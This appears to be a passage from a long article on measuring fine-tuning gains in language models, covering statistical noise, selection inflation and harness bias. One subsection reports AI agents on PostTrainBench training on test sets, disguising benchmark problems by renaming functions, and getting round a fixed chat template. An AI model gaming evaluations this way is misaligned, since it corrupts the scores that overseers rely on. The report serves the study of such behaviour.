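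*Spurious Rewards*, the first of the seven papers, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4 percent on MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues used 64.3 percent as the starting score, from *Sober Reasoning*, and Wu and colleagues later measured 72.2 percent without a template. The table compares the final scores in *Spurious Rewards* with each starting score.

| Starting score (%) | Gain with a reward for boxing | Gain with random rewards | Gain with correct rewards |
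|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4 | +13.8 | +21.4 | +29.1 |
| 64.3 | −1.1 | +6.5 | +14.2 |
| 72.2 | −9.0 | −1.4 | +6.3 |

Measured against the middle baseline, training a model only to box its answers produces no gain, as expected if a standard evaluation already extracts the model's answers correctly. Against the highest baseline, the gain from random rewards disappears and the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about a fifth of its reported size.

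The last two rows mix scores from different harnesses, which is the main weakness of the argument. One critic pointed out that a better harness might also raise the trained models' scores by 15 points, leaving the gains as large as before. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They accepted the critic's milder conclusion that the papers contained too little evidence to justify confidence in their claims.

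The critic also noted that Qwen's own report gives the base model 55.4 percent with four examples, so 49 percent seemed believable. Chandak and colleagues replied that this figure is for the full MATH test set, and that two other research groups had measured 63.6 and 64.8 percent on MATH-500. This reply is only partly convincing, because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test set and chance would normally account for a difference of only a few points. Most of the gap probably comes from the evaluation settings, which suggests that even a developer's official score depends on them.

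The results on chat templates make a uniform increase unlikely. Removing the template added more than 20 points to the Qwen base models' scores and less than two to the fine-tuned models', so this correction, at least, would shrink the gains from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was adaptation to the template. But they did not test every trained model both with and without the template, and a MATH-500 score without the template may include recalled answers.

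### Fine-tuning that ties a model to one prompt

Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to its prompt. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) fine-tuned models for a system that recommends one of five actions, such as SHIP or DELAY, for a company's planned product or policy change. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B chose the right action in 73 percent of cases with the system's usual prompt, but in 0 percent of the same cases with a more general prompt.

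The general prompt led models to invent actions outside the list, such as "delay_release", which the scoring program counted as wrong. The fine-tuned model fell from 8 correct answers out of 11 (73 percent) with the usual prompt to 0 with the general one. Khedar and colleagues attribute this drop to SFT, which they say tied the model's output format closely to the usual prompt. The model scored higher than both other models tested when given the usual prompt, but lower than both when given the general one. The sample is small, but a drop from 8 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

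On the full set of 50 cases, the same training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 46 to 6 percent and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 16 to 60 percent. The program could read all 50 of Qwen's answers before training but only 15 afterwards. Only 3 of those 15 were correct, which is no better than choosing randomly among five actions, so unreadable answers explain only part of the drop. The program could already read all of Llama's answers before training, so its gain cannot have come from making more answers readable.

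A clearer prompt also removed most of the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's lead over larger commercial models. With the usual prompt, which did not define the task's five actions, it scored 62 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 scored between 38 and 46 percent. When Khedar and colleagues added the definitions, the commercial models scored between 66 and 80 percent and the fine-tuned model scored 78 percent.

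## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

When two models each give one answer per item, their scores usually have to differ by about 3.5 points on MATH-500 or IFEval, and about 4.6 on MBPP+, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These figures apply to comparisons between two particular checkpoints. Showing that one training method is better than another takes a larger difference or several training runs of each method, because each run produces a slightly different model.

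### The standard error of one score

A benchmark's items are a sample of the items it could have contained. Lightman and colleagues drew the MATH-500 problems at random from 5,000, and a different draw would have given the same model a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a model that passes a share p of n items, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model solves 80 percent of MATH-500, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. If researchers kept drawing new sets of 500 problems and calculating an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on problems of this kind.

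| Test | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Gap needed if the errors are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 5.0 |
| IFEval | 80 | 1.7 | ±3.4 | 4.8 |
| MBPP+ | 70 | 2.4 | ±4.6 | 6.5 |
| Mean of the three | 76.7 | 1.1 | ±2.2 | 3.2 |

The standard error of the mean of the three benchmark scores is √(1.8² + 1.7² + 2.4²) / 3, or 1.1 points. This is smaller than the standard error of any single benchmark score because the mean uses all 1,419 items.

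The IFEval row applies to prompt-level accuracy. The formula is less exact for instruction-level accuracy, because a model that misreads a prompt may break several of its constraints at once. For such cases, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The correction for IFEval should be much smaller, since each prompt has at most three constraints.

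These intervals account only for chance in the selection of items, not for leaked or faulty items or the choice of prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60 percent too small.

### Comparing two models item by item

If two scores have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is

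√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

For two models scoring near 80 percent on MATH-500, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, so the gap would have to reach about 5 points to be significant at the 95 percent level. But this calculation assumes that each model answered a separate set of problems. When both answer the same 500, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and comparing the models problem by problem removes this shared effect.

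Suppose a model solves 400 MATH-500 problems before fine-tuning and 415 afterwards, a gain of 3 points. Problems that both versions solve, or both fail, do not help to show which is better. Suppose that only the fine-tuned version solves 25 of the others, and only the original solves 10. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a simple test for such counts:

z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) = 2.5.

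A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 35 problems would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

The two versions could instead disagree more often, with 65 problems that only the fine-tuned version solves and 50 that only the original solves. The scores are still 80 and 83 percent, but z falls to 15 / √115 = 1.4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The same 3-point gain is therefore good evidence in the first case but weak evidence here, and a reader cannot tell which case applies from the two percentages alone.

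Most papers report only percentages. For these, Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the standard error of an item-by-item difference is about the same as that of a single score. A gap is then significant if it is at least as large as the figure in the "95% interval" column of the table. The rule comes from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so it is less certain for IFEval. A model and a lightly fine-tuned copy of it may also agree on more items than most pairs do, in which case a smaller gap is enough. Checking this requires the results for each item, which tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, take as input.

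If a fine-tuned model gains on all three benchmarks with a z of 1.3 on each, none of the gains is significant alone, but together they can be. Wang suggests adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number, which gives 3.9 / √3 = 2.3. This would be evidence that the model improved on at least one benchmark, but not that it improved on all three.

A result that is not significant does not show that two models are equally good. If fine-tuning adds 3.5 points on MATH-500, the measured gain will fall below 3.5, and so miss significance, about half the time. By Miller's formula, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain only if the gain is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors of the difference. That is 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 6.6 on MBPP+. In an illustrative case, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference this reliably.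 Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, which is more than any of the three benchmarks has.

### What repeated sampling can and cannot fix

The chance error in a comparison has three sources. The first is the choice of items. The second is the random sampling of answers, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The third is training, because a new run with a different random seed (the number that sets the starting point for all random choices) produces a different model. If each method has R training runs, and each resulting model answers every item K times, the standard error of the difference between methods is roughly

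√(s_items² + s_answers² / (K × R) + 2 × s_training² / R).

More answers per item reduce only the middle term. More training runs reduce the last two, and only a larger test reduces the first.

Wang measured the noise from the choice of items and the noise from sampling answers on MATH-500, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. In comparisons between models, the item noise was typically less than half the sampling noise. At an accuracy near 80 percent, total noise of 1.8 points would consist of at most about 0.8 points from items and about 1.6 from sampling, because their squares add up to the square of the total. Averaging over many answers per problem could reduce the gap needed to distinguish two checkpoints from 3.5 points to about 1.6.

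The next table adds variation between training runs, with an assumed standard deviation of 2 points.

| Training runs per method | Answers per problem | Standard error (points) | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Under this assumption, sixteen answers per problem help much less than five training runs, though the runs usually cost far more.

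Treating repeated answers to the same problem as independent results also understates the standard error. If a model answers each of 500 problems sixteen times and scores 80 percent, treating the 8,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.45 points. Under Wang's model of how difficulty varies between items, the true figure is about 1.3 points.

Greedy decoding does not solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. With greedy decoding, the model always gets a question right if that chance is above 50 percent and wrong otherwise. Its answer to each question no longer varies, but the variance between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

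Running the same test several times and reporting the spread measures only the noise from sampling answers. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports this spread for 14 models, each run three times on every test during the development of Olmo 3. The standard deviation was 0.88 points for IFEval and 0.25 for MATH. These figures are much smaller than the standard errors above because every run used the same items. As a practical rule, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

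A curve of test scores during training has the same limitation, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. The curve can still help when answer noise is the main problem. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Comparing them item by item gave a z of 1.7, and averaging each item's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

### A re-test of published gains

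In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how far chance and test settings could explain the gains reported for small reasoning models. They ran nine models on three mathematics tests, with 20 random seeds each. The models were not retrained, so the seeds affected only how they sampled their answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on another competition test, which has 40.

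MATH-500 scores were steadier. In a larger comparison with three seeds per model, the standard deviation was below 2 points for all but two models. The exceptions were the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base model, at 5.5 points, and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with reinforcement learning, at 6.5. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but values this large suggest that weak models can be much less stable.

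Decoding settings also affected scores. Across the three tests, changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8.

The hardware also appeared to affect scores. One model's average score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, and MATH-500 scores differed between clusters too. Each AIME average came from ten runs, and sampling noise alone could spread five such averages by around 4 points, so the hardware may not account for the full 8-point difference.

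Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under one set of conditions. The table gives their MATH-500 scores for reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Alibaba's Instruct version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9 | 84.1 to 87.9 (nine models) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 (three models) | 82.9 |
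| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.9 and 83.9 | 77.1 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had added little to the distilled model, which had already learned from a larger model's solutions. Of the nine models derived from it, they found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. FastCuRL scored about the same on MATH-500 (87.9 percent, against 87.8 for DeepScaleR), but they rate it lower because its gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 AIME. FastCuRL scored 27.0 percent on that test and DeepScaleR 30.3, a difference of one problem in 30.

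The gains over the Qwen base models range from 12 to 22 points, far more than sampling can explain. They do not necessarily reflect greater mathematical ability, because random rewards and a better prompt can raise these models' scores by similar amounts. Only one of the six trained models, Open Reasoner Zero at 83.9 percent, clearly beat Alibaba's Instruct version on MATH-500.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. Two of the SFT models they evaluated, s1.1 and OpenThinker, scored 80.8 and 88.3 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model both were fine-tuned from. But both were trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so the advantage may come from the data rather than the training method.

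### Variation between training runs

The re-test included only one trained model per method, so it could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. With greedy decoding, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the paper's Greek reasoning test.

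This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any dataset or training recipe they had compared, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated that the variation between runs was roughly twice the error from the choice of items. Much of the low score came from the logic questions, and in that run the model left out the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two. Changing the seed can therefore affect how often the harness can extract a model's answers, as well as how well the model reasons.

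Three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works out how many runs a claim needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain Δ at the 5 percent level, each of the two methods needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

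runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points. The last row of the table gives the resulting numbers, and the other rows apply the formula to steadier training.

| σ (points) | Runs per method for a 5-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 44 | 99 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The smallest run counts are too low, because the formula assumes that σ is known, and a single run gives no information about it.

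The figure of 99 runs is not a general rule for the three benchmarks, because σ depends on the model, the training method and the test, and Verma does not name the test behind the 5-point estimate. In one of Verma's own comparisons, training with weights stored at 4-bit precision reduced σ to about a third, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 6. Wang found that differences between training seeds were significant more often than chance would predict on one test and less often on another. A fine-tuner claiming a gain of a few points therefore has to measure σ for their own set-up.

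The extra runs are unnecessary if the aim is only to choose between two finished checkpoints. An item-by-item comparison can show which one does better on this kind of item, even if its advantage came from a lucky seed. Extra runs are needed to support a claim that the data or the method caused the improvement and would do so again.

### How much room is left at the top

As scores approach the maximum, models differ only on the hardest items and the faulty ones. Lambert notes that scores on most tests level off at 90 to 95 percent because some of the reference answers are wrong.

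Even some small models had little room to improve on MATH-500 in 2025. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.1 percent, failing only about 30 problems. A better model would have to solve at least six of these, without failing any that the first model solved, for the difference to be statistically significant. The DeepSeek model scored only 39.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, however, which leaves much more room to measure improvement.

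MATH-500 can still show large differences for weaker models. Even in their best settings, *Limite 1B* and the Olmo-3-7B base model scored only about 80 percent in 2026, so a gain of five or ten points would be visible.

GPT-5 was already close to the maximum score on IFEval in 2025. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not, but *STAIF* reports a difference of only 1.4 points between them, and about 2.8 would be needed to tell the two models apart. The Tulu model trained on IFEval's own constraints scored higher than both. Models with this kind of training have little room left to improve their IFEval scores, whatever their general ability.

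If broken tasks limit MBPP+ scores to about 93 percent, a model at 85 percent can pass only about 29 more tasks. Smaller models have much more room to improve. Before fine-tuning, for example, Olmo 3 Instruct passed less than half of the original MBPP tasks it was tested on, and the stricter tests in MBPP+ would normally lower that score.

Scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on these three tests are hard to find, probably because developers have moved to harder benchmarks. Much smaller models had reached 94 percent on MATH-500 and 92 percent on IFEval by 2025, so neither test is likely to separate the strongest models.

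## What happens when an optimiser selects on these scores?

An optimiser that tests many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will, on average, report a score that is too high, even if no test item has leaked. It may also keep the wrong candidate, because a training recipe can score well by suiting the evaluation harness instead of producing a better model. Selection can still find better models if the true differences between candidates are large compared with the effects of chance and the harness.

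The earlier formula for a measured score, s = q + e, left out the harness. A fuller version is

s = q + b + e,

where q is the model's true ability, e is chance error, which averages zero, and b is a bias that depends on both the training recipe and the harness. If a harness cannot read some of a model's correct answers, b is negative for that model. Repeating the test with new problems changes e, but b stays much the same.

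All of this can happen without a test item in the training data, as Matton and colleagues noted about choosing checkpoints. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of the shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes leaks through the data from leaks through the evaluator, where repeated queries to the same test set pass information about it to the model.

### How chance inflates the winner's score

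Suppose twenty checkpoints would each solve 80 percent of problems like those in MATH-500. The standard error of each score is 1.79 points, which the previous section rounded to 1.8. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

80 + 1.87 × 1.79 = 83.3 percent.

The winner looks 3.3 points better than it is, although all twenty checkpoints are equally good.

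This calculation treats the errors as independent, but checkpoints scored on the same problems all score higher if the set happens to be easy and lower if it happens to be hard. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) therefore divides the chance error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each one. Only the specific part inflates the winner's score on average. The shared part can still make that score too high or too low, but its average is zero.

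The size of the specific part depends on how often the candidates disagree. If two equally accurate models get different results on a share d of n items, its standard deviation is

√(d / 2n).

Two models that each score 80 percent, with independent errors, would disagree on 32 percent of problems. Wang's rule of thumb for typical pairs of models implies about 16 percent, and checkpoints trained with similar recipes may disagree less often. The table gives the expected inflation, in points, for equally good candidates on a 500-item test.

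| Candidates | 32% disagreement (independent) | 16% disagreement | 7% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, so trying 1,000 instead of 20 less than doubles it. The size of the test matters more, and using 125 items instead of 500 would double every figure in the table.

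Inflation on real leaderboards is often smaller, because most entries are not close to the top. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 items. If all 173 were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be nearly 5 points too high. They estimate the actual inflation at 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates for first place range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

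These estimates come from repeatedly drawing a smaller random sample of the tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. The method measures how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set, then scales this excess down to match the full number of tasks. Each sample keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method allows for errors that models share.

In a test that ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the first-placed model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

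An inflation of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. A private test would have the same problem, because this inflation comes from chance, not from leaked items.

### Searches that build on their own winners

Many optimisers run for several rounds, starting each from the previous winner. Hu and Tang studied a search of this kind in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program scored them on a small set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The model's weights never changed, but a fine-tuner who keeps a checkpoint only if it beats the last one kept follows the same rule.

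When the search used 16 items, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

This rule can inflate a gain even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a new recipe is truly worse than the current one by one standard error of the measured difference. It will still score higher by chance about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, by Hu and Tang's calculation, the measured difference is too favourable to the new recipe by an average of 1.53 standard errors. The optimiser records an average gain of about half a standard error and keeps the worse model.

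Reusing the same items may also limit the damage. Once a candidate wins by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, so the optimiser accepts fewer changes and may reject real improvements too. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

### When a recipe suits the harness

Larger tests and repeated sampling reduce chance error but not the bias b. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two recipes for fine-tuning a model on mathematics. Recipe A trains on uniform solutions that always box the answer. Recipe B trains on more varied solutions and produces the model that is better at mathematics. Each score is the share of problems solved multiplied by the share of answers that a strict parser can read.

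| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (%) | 62 | 68 |
| Readable answers, no worked examples (%) | 97 | 85 |
| **Score, no worked examples (%)** | **60.1** | **57.8** |
| Readable answers, four worked examples (%) | 98 | 97 |
| **Score, four worked examples (%)** | **60.8** | **66.0** |

Without worked examples, the optimiser selects A, although B solves more problems. Four examples show both models where to put the answer, which reverses the ranking. Sampling more answers without the examples would only make the optimiser select A more consistently. A might be the right choice if the finished model has to produce boxed answers without examples, but its higher score doesn't mean it is better at mathematics.

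Prompt wording can have a much larger effect than this. For another search problem in *BoLT*, Chew and colleagues scored 5,014 prompts on MATH-500 using Qwen3-14B without worked examples. A prompt asking for a concise, technical solution scored 81.0 percent, while one asking for only the final answer scored 37.4 percent. An optimiser comparing recipes under the second prompt might favour one that taught the model to reason despite the instruction.

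A search can also tune a model to a particular decoding rule. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models by searching over a few added parameters, and compared the results with GRPO. GRPO has to train on sampled answers, whereas their search can directly maximise accuracy under greedy decoding. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one trainable parameter, their method beat GRPO on GSM8K by 0.4 points when they searched and tested with sampled answers, and by 5.9 points when they did both with greedy decoding. Comparing the methods only under greedy decoding would therefore make the difference between them look much larger.

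### How much of the winner's lead is real

A simple extension of Hu and Tang's model shows how bias and chance compete with true ability. If all three vary independently and follow normal distributions, the winner's expected lead over the average of twenty candidates is

1.87 × √(V_q + V_b + V_e),

where the V terms are the variances of true ability, bias and candidate-specific chance error. Each source contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance. The standard deviations in the first three columns below are invented, and all figures are in points.

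| Spread of true ability | Spread of bias | Chance error | Winner's lead | Real part | From bias | From chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

The winner in the last row is a smaller real improvement than the winner in the first row, even though its search appears the most successful. The recipes differ more in how well they suit the harness than in true ability, so the optimiser mostly selects for fit to the harness.

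### When one benchmark dominates the average

An optimiser that maximises an average will favour the benchmark whose score is easiest to raise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one recipe raises IFEval by 15 points but lowers MATH-500 by 4 and MBPP+ by 3, while another raises the three scores by 2, 3 and 2 points respectively. The first recipe raises the mean by 2.7 points and the second by 2.3, so the search chooses the recipe that made the model worse at mathematics and code.

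The first recipe's IFEval gain is plausible, since training on IFEval's own constraints raised one Qwen model's score by nearly 20 points. *BoLT* uses this same unweighted mean in one problem. In another version of the problem, Chew and colleagues give the optimiser the three scores separately, so it can look for mixtures where no score can improve without another getting worse.

Unequal noise can also bias a search. If two recipes are equally good, the one with more variable scores is more likely to produce the highest score among many. A third version of the problem therefore adds noise to MATH-500 scores, whose amount depends on the data mixture.

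### A Bayesian search over fine-tuning recipes

Liu and colleagues used a real search of this kind to fine-tune two Qwen3 base models. A language model first listed datasets, ways to generate more data, mixing proportions and training settings, then proposed recipes from that list. A Bayesian search used the results so far to predict how well each untried recipe would do in each of three domains, and how uncertain each prediction was. It then tried the recipe with the largest expected improvement in the trade-offs between the domains.

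The final objective is the mean of the three domain scores. The mathematics score averages the 2025 AIME and GSM8K. The coding and tool-use score averages HumanEval and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The science and health score averages GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and part of HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

In the run with Qwen3-1.7B and the agent model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mean score across the six benchmarks rose from 7.0 to 45.3. BFCL contributed most to the gain, with its rise from 0 to 91 percent accounting for about 40 percent of it. Although the winning recipe maximised the search's objective, it scored only 16.1 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where random guessing would give 25 percent.

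The search scored each recipe on half of every benchmark except HealthBench, for which it used 50 of 245 items. Liu and colleagues then tested the winning recipe on the full benchmarks.

| Agent model | Fine-tuned model | Recipes tried | Search score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-4B | 9 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
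| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-4B | 8 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

The average drop from the search score to the full score is only 0.2 points, but the full benchmarks include the items used in the search. If the search score is inflated by x points on half the items, the full score is still inflated by about x/2, so the drop is only about half the inflation. Doubling it gives an average inflation of about 0.4 points, which is still small. The searches tried few recipes, and some of them badly damaged function calling, so luck probably had little influence on which one won.

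The safeguards in this study target contamination and do not prevent selection inflation or a bias towards recipes that suit the harness. They ban benchmark questions, answers and altered versions of either from the training data and from prompts used to generate data. Automatic checks reject unsuitable sources, including any with HealthBench's official marking criteria. The software records the data used, and the agent cannot edit the evaluation scripts or start from a different model.

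The Qwen3-1.7B run also shows that one project's training data can include another's test. The datasets available for training the model for HumanEval included MBPP and MBPP+. The rules allowed this, but MBPP+ would no longer be a fair test of a model trained on those datasets.

### A merged model that won only on the small test

Model merging combines the weights of existing models, and the optimiser sets how much to take from each. In *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables*, Niloy (2026) merged the Mistral-7B base model with its instruction-tuned version. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, adjusted the merge over 15 rounds of eight candidates, using about 100 GSM8K questions.

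| Model | GSM8K subset, 97 questions (%) | Full GSM8K test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.8 | 6.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 85.4 | 36.8 |
| Plain average of the two | 84.4 | 34.6 |
| Merge with random settings | 86.5 | 23.6 |
| Merge tuned by the search | 88.1 | 28.6 |

On the subset, the tuned merge beat the instruction-tuned model by 2.7 points. This lead is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 97 questions, about 3.6 points, and the search had many chances to find a merge that scored well by luck. On the full test, the tuned merge scored 8.2 points lower than the instruction-tuned model.

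Selection cannot explain the whole reversal, because the two original models were not tuned on the subset and their scores also fell, by 37 and 49 points, on the full test. The prompts or marking rules must have differed too, so the tuned merge may have lost its lead partly because it suited the first harness. Niloy also suggests that the two models were hard to merge, because the base model was weak at mathematics and its weights differed greatly from the other model's.

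The search helped, since the tuned merge beat the random ones by 5 points on the full test. But it improved a type of merge that did worse than averaging the two models.

Other searches select on different problems from those in the final test. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) selected merges on a Japanese version of GSM8K and reported the merged models' scores on the Japanese part of MGSM, another mathematics test. One search algorithm beat another on both, but the difference on MGSM was not so significant. Kulkarni and colleagues scored candidates on random batches of training problems and kept MATH-500 for the final test, although their MATH-500 scores can still reflect contamination in the original models.

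### AI agents that train on the test

In *PostTrainBench*, an AI agent has ten hours and one GPU to raise a base model's score on a given benchmark. The agent can run the official evaluation as often as time allows, so selecting on test scores is part of the task. Another AI model checks each run's code for rule violations, such as training on test data, and flagged runs receive the base model's score.

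The checks produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer overall, was flagged in 12 of its 84 runs (14 percent), eight of them on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged. The agents therefore seem to have followed the rules in most runs, although the checker may have missed some violations or flagged code that broke no rules.

Some violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. In one run, Opus 4.6 included HumanEval problems in its training data and added "_custom" to the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's evaluation data, apparently because the public dataset labels that data "train".

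Other cases were less direct. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL items its model had failed and generated training examples for those failure patterns. It also used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval. A search for exact copies could miss both. Gemini 3 Pro had trained a model with the wrong chat template, so it got round the fixed template by changing the model's declared type, which made the evaluation script use the template from training. It mentioned this in its final message.

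The harness also made ordinary fine-tuning look more effective. The base models averaged 7.5 percent with a chat template and, on most benchmarks, no worked examples. With examples and no template, they averaged 18.1 percent. The best agent's models reached 23.2 percent, so prompting alone could have supplied about two-thirds of the gain. (The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 percent for the best agent.)

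BFCL has a large effect on this comparison, even though it has the smallest weight in the benchmark, 7.5 percent. Opus 4.6 raised the base models' BFCL score from 1.5 to 75.9 percent, which accounts for more than a third of its weighted gain. Without BFCL, Opus 4.6's total falls from 23.2 to 17.5, slightly below the 18.0 that the base models get with worked examples. The fine-tuned models still have the advantage of not needing those examples, but there is little sign that the training added ability outside function calling.

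### Can selection on a public test still find better models?

The highest score is often the best guide developers have for choosing between checkpoints. If the candidates' scores are equally noisy and the harness treats them alike, inflation raises the reported score but doesn't make the highest scorer a bad choice. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between asking which candidate did best on the items used in the search and asking how well a candidate chosen this way would do on new items. The winner's search score answers the first question but overestimates performance on new items.

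Hu and Tang found that searches with inflated scores could still produce large real gains. On TREC, a question-classification test, rewriting a one-sentence instruction raised a small Qwen model's held-out accuracy by 13.7 points with 16 items used for selection and by 24.2 points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help overall. Accepting only statistically significant improvements on the 16 items reduced the real gains of the two Qwen models tested by 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC.

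The results were much worse when the starting instruction was already good. In the planned runs with a newer model, the reported gains from searches with 16 items were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points.

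Selection is most useful early in fine-tuning, when recipes differ a lot and the model has much to gain. A search over twenty recipes on MATH-500 could find a real improvement of several points if the resulting models' true abilities vary by two points or more. If they vary by only half a point, as may happen when someone adjusts an already good recipe, the winner's lead will be mostly luck. Comparing the winner's search score with a baseline measured only once exaggerates the improvement, because the winner's score was selected as the highest of twenty and the baseline's was not.

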